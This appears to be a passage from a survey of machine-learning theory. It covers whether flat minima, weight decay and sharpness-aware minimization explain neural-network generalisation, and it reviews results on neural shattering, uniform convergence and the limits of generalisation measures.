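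### Neural shattering in many dimensions

Liang and colleagues extended the inequality to d-dimensional inputs spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1. Each neuron fires on one side of a plane, and if that plane is at distance t from the centre, the neuron's term in the sum is multiplied by roughly (1 − t)^(d+2). When d = 10, this factor is about 4,000 times smaller for a neuron whose plane is halfway out than for one whose plane passes through the centre, so the first neuron can have much larger weights without making the solution sharp.

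Neurons near the surface activate on small caps of the ball that contain few training examples. In high dimensions, exponentially many of these caps fit without overlapping, and most of the data lie near the surface. The outer tenth of the radius contains 65% of the volume of a ten-dimensional ball and 99.997% of the volume of a hundred-dimensional one. A guarantee that covered only the interior would therefore leave out nearly all the data.

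Liang and colleagues call the result neural shattering because the neurons' planes break the dataset into small pieces. Each neuron fires on few examples but keeps large weights, which is how their ten-input network fitted noise at a large learning rate.

They do prove that the gap of every flat network over the whole ball is at most of order N^(−1/(2d+2)), but this guarantee gets much weaker as d grows. They also show that, for any method of estimating the population loss from the training set, the worst-case error over all flat networks and data distributions shrinks no faster than N^(−2/(d+1)). These rates ignore logarithms and constants that depend on d. For networks with small weights, which weight decay favours, the gap shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/4) for any d. The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve each rate.

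| Number of inputs | Flat networks, proved guarantee | Flat networks, best possible guarantee | Networks with small weights, proved guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,096 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 4.2 million | 45 | 16 |
| 50 | 5 × 10^30 | 47 million | 16 |

The true requirement for flat networks is between the figures in the first two columns. With more than seven inputs, even the best possible rate for flat networks is slower than the proved rate for networks with small weights, so the advantage of small weights isn't explained by a loose proof for flat networks.

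They prove similar rates for a network's squared distance from the true function when the labels are noisy. For flat networks that fit the training data well, this distance shrinks at least as fast as N^(−(d+3)/(2d²+6d+3)), and no method can guarantee a rate faster than N^(−2/(d+1)) for the whole class of functions they consider. Even with a single input, the guaranteed rate is N^(−4/11) and the limit is N^(−1/2). Both are slower than the N^(−4/5) that Qiao and colleagues proved for the interior, so including the edges makes the guarantee much worse.

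Liang and colleagues also trained networks on 32 to 512 noisy examples of a linear function with one to five inputs. With five inputs and no weight decay, the error fell roughly as N^(−0.1), so halving it would take about 1,000 times as much data. With weight decay and a smaller learning rate, it fell faster than N^(−0.5), so four times as much data would more than halve it.

The theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly over a ball. Real images are far from evenly spread, which makes noise harder to fit. The rates therefore show what can go wrong in high dimensions, but they are poor estimates of how much data an image classifier needs.

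### Labels that depend on a few directions

Weight decay has an advantage in these theorems because flat networks can have very large weights. In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) study a setting in which the flattest networks must have small output weights. Each input consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers, and the label depends on only a few directions in the input space, plus noise. The training set has about d examples. The network has one hidden layer without biases and at least as many neurons as examples.

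Its activation function is homogeneous, which means that multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α^c. For ReLU c is 1, and for a neuron that squares its input c is 2. The rescaling that leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged therefore works here too. Vardhan and colleagues calculate how flat this can make a network. For ReLU, the lowest trace is about

√d · Σ|aⱼ|

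where the aⱼ are the output weights when every neuron's incoming weights have length 1. No exact fit can have a trace much below √d.

They then define a class of networks that fit the training data exactly but generalise badly. The neurons in these networks point in well-separated directions, nearly all at right angles to the directions that determine the label. Their values therefore contain almost no information about the labels, and the network needs large output weights to fit the data. For ReLU, even the most favourable rescaling leaves the trace at least about √N times the minimum, where N is the number of training examples, or about 100 times with 10,000 examples. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling can make any good network sharp, but it cannot make these bad networks as flat as the flattest ones.

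Other bad networks might still reach the minimum. To rule them out, Vardhan and colleagues assume that the labels are a sum of functions of single directions plus very little noise, and that a small network can approximate this sum very closely. Under these assumptions, every exact fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum has a population loss close to the lowest possible.

The noise condition is strict. With 10,000 examples, 20,000 neurons and labels of typical size 1, the standard deviation of the noise must be below roughly 0.00007, ignoring constants. It must be ten times smaller to guarantee that the excess loss shrinks as N^(−1/4). With more noise, even good exact fits need large output weights, so the trace no longer separates them from bad ones.

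In experiments with 100 input coordinates and 500 examples, flatter solutions had lower population loss when the labels depended on five directions. The link was weak for ReLU networks when the labels depended on one direction. When the labels depended on 50 directions in a way that this kind of network approximates badly, the flattest solution had high population loss.

Vardhan and colleagues say that their theorems also hold for networks with biases, because the lookup table of Wen and colleagues requires every training input to be an extreme point, and normally distributed inputs would not all be extreme points. This appears to be a mistake. With as many inputs as dimensions, none is a weighted average of the others, so all are extreme points.

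In this setting, a network with biases can act as a lookup table. Suppose there are 100 examples with 100 coordinates each. Each example gets a neuron whose weights are proportional to that example, with a bias set so that the neuron fires only if the weighted sum is more than half its value on that example. A new input has about a 3 in 10 million chance of making a given neuron fire. With the right scaling, the network fits every label with the lowest possible trace and outputs zero on nearly every new input. The theorems therefore need networks without biases, as the earlier theorem of Wen and colleagues did.

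### A guarantee for SAM at a tiny radius

A theorem about a training method doesn't have to settle whether all flat solutions generalise well. Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, prove such a theorem for SAM on two-class problems, using a network with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. They train only the hidden layer, and they assume that some weights within a distance g(ε) of the starting weights have a training loss of at most ε.

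Their proof uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network changes when one training example is replaced. If T is the number of steps, ε is at most 1/T and the network is wide enough, the expected generalisation gap is at most of order

g(ε)²/N + 1/T

For data that the network can separate with a clear margin from near its starting weights, g(ε) grows only as the logarithm of 1/ε. With about N steps, the bound then shrinks almost as fast as 1/N. Unlike typical PAC-Bayes bounds for SAM, this bound doesn't depend on the total number of weights.

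But the theorem requires the radius ρ to be at most 1/(ηT²). With a learning rate η of 0.1 and T = 10,000 steps, that is 10^(−7), which is 25,000 times smaller than the smallest radius in the experiments of Mason-Williams and colleagues. The theorem gives the same bound for ρ = 0, which is plain gradient descent, so it shows that SAM with a tiny radius does no harm, but it doesn't show that seeking flatness helps.

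With tanh activations, inputs of length at most 1, a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the theorem also needs more than a trillion hidden neurons. Sun and Lin's version for stochastic gradients allows a larger radius but requires a learning rate of order 1/T.

### Bounds that hold for a whole set of networks

Many generalisation bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that training and test error are close for every classifier in some set at once. The simplest example is the bound for a finite class of classifiers. A natural way to improve such a bound is to shrink the set, for instance to the classifiers that gradient descent produces.

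Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, construct examples where uniform convergence fails even when applied only to classifiers that gradient descent outputs and whose test error is below some small ε. In these examples, it cannot guarantee a test error below 1 − ε. If every classifier in the set has a test error below 1%, the best guarantee is a test error of 99%.

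For a bound to be this bad, the set must contain a classifier that does well on new data but misclassifies nearly all of the given training examples. Gradient descent would not produce that classifier from those examples, but it could from a different training set, so the bound still has to cover it.

These examples include linear classifiers and neural networks, but they do not show that uniform convergence fails for every trained network. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that uniform convergence may still work for gradient descent with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

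### What the training set cannot reveal

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a broader limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. They consider any estimate of the true error that uses only the training set and the trained classifier. A generalisation bound is tight if it is close to the true error, so a bound that uses only these two inputs and is tight for all data and all training methods would be a good estimate.

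The theorem uses the VC dimension V, the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Suppose V is 1,000 and the training set has 500 of these inputs, and training returns a classifier h that fits them all. There are two ways this could have happened:

1. The true labels are exactly those that h gives, so its true error is zero.
2. The true labels come from another classifier that agrees with h on the training set, and training picked h at random from everything that fits. Then h is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, which gives a true error of about 25%.

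The training set and h are the same in both cases, so the estimate is also the same. It must be wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

In general, if the training set has N examples and N is at most V/2, then for any estimate, the error is at least about (V − N)/(4V) in roughly half of the cases in at least one of these two scenarios. This lower bound is 1/8 when N is V/2 and approaches 1/4 when N is much smaller than V. The theorem applies to labels drawn from all possible labellings and to many ways of choosing among the classifiers that fit, so it does not depend on one contrived dataset.

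Gastpar and colleagues argue that the result covers sharpness and PAC-Bayes flatness measures, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. Sharpness depends on the weights as well as the classifier, but the problem remains if both scenarios end with the same weights.

The theorem allows a bound to be valid but loose, or tight on some kinds of data. It also allows a measure to rank ordinary networks well without estimating their errors accurately. The bound of Qiao and colleagues is consistent with the theorem because flat networks with one input cannot fit arbitrary labels in the interior of the data, so the number of examples there can exceed the number such networks can memorise.

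Knowing exactly how a network was trained doesn't always make it possible to estimate its test error accurately. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a class of functions is rich enough, a method that learns some of them well cannot also have an accurate error estimate for all of them. In their main example, each function multiplies the input's coordinates by fixed whole numbers, adds the results and takes the remainder after division by 11, which gives 11 possible labels. Any two different functions in this class agree on only 1/11 of the inputs, so a trained classifier's true error is either zero or about 91%.

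Suppose a training method returns one of a particular subset of these functions whenever one of them fits the data. With fewer examples than coordinates, a function outside the subset may fit the data equally well. Even with a complete description of the method, no estimate can be within 45 percentage points of the true error more than about 60% of the time. Choosing between estimates of zero and 91% by coin flip would get that close half the time.

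Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterised networks state which data distributions it is meant for, or which assumptions about the training method make it tight. Low rank, constant labels near each example and dependence on a few directions are assumptions about the data. Held-out examples avoid the problem because they provide new information about the labels, but they measure the error and do little to explain it.
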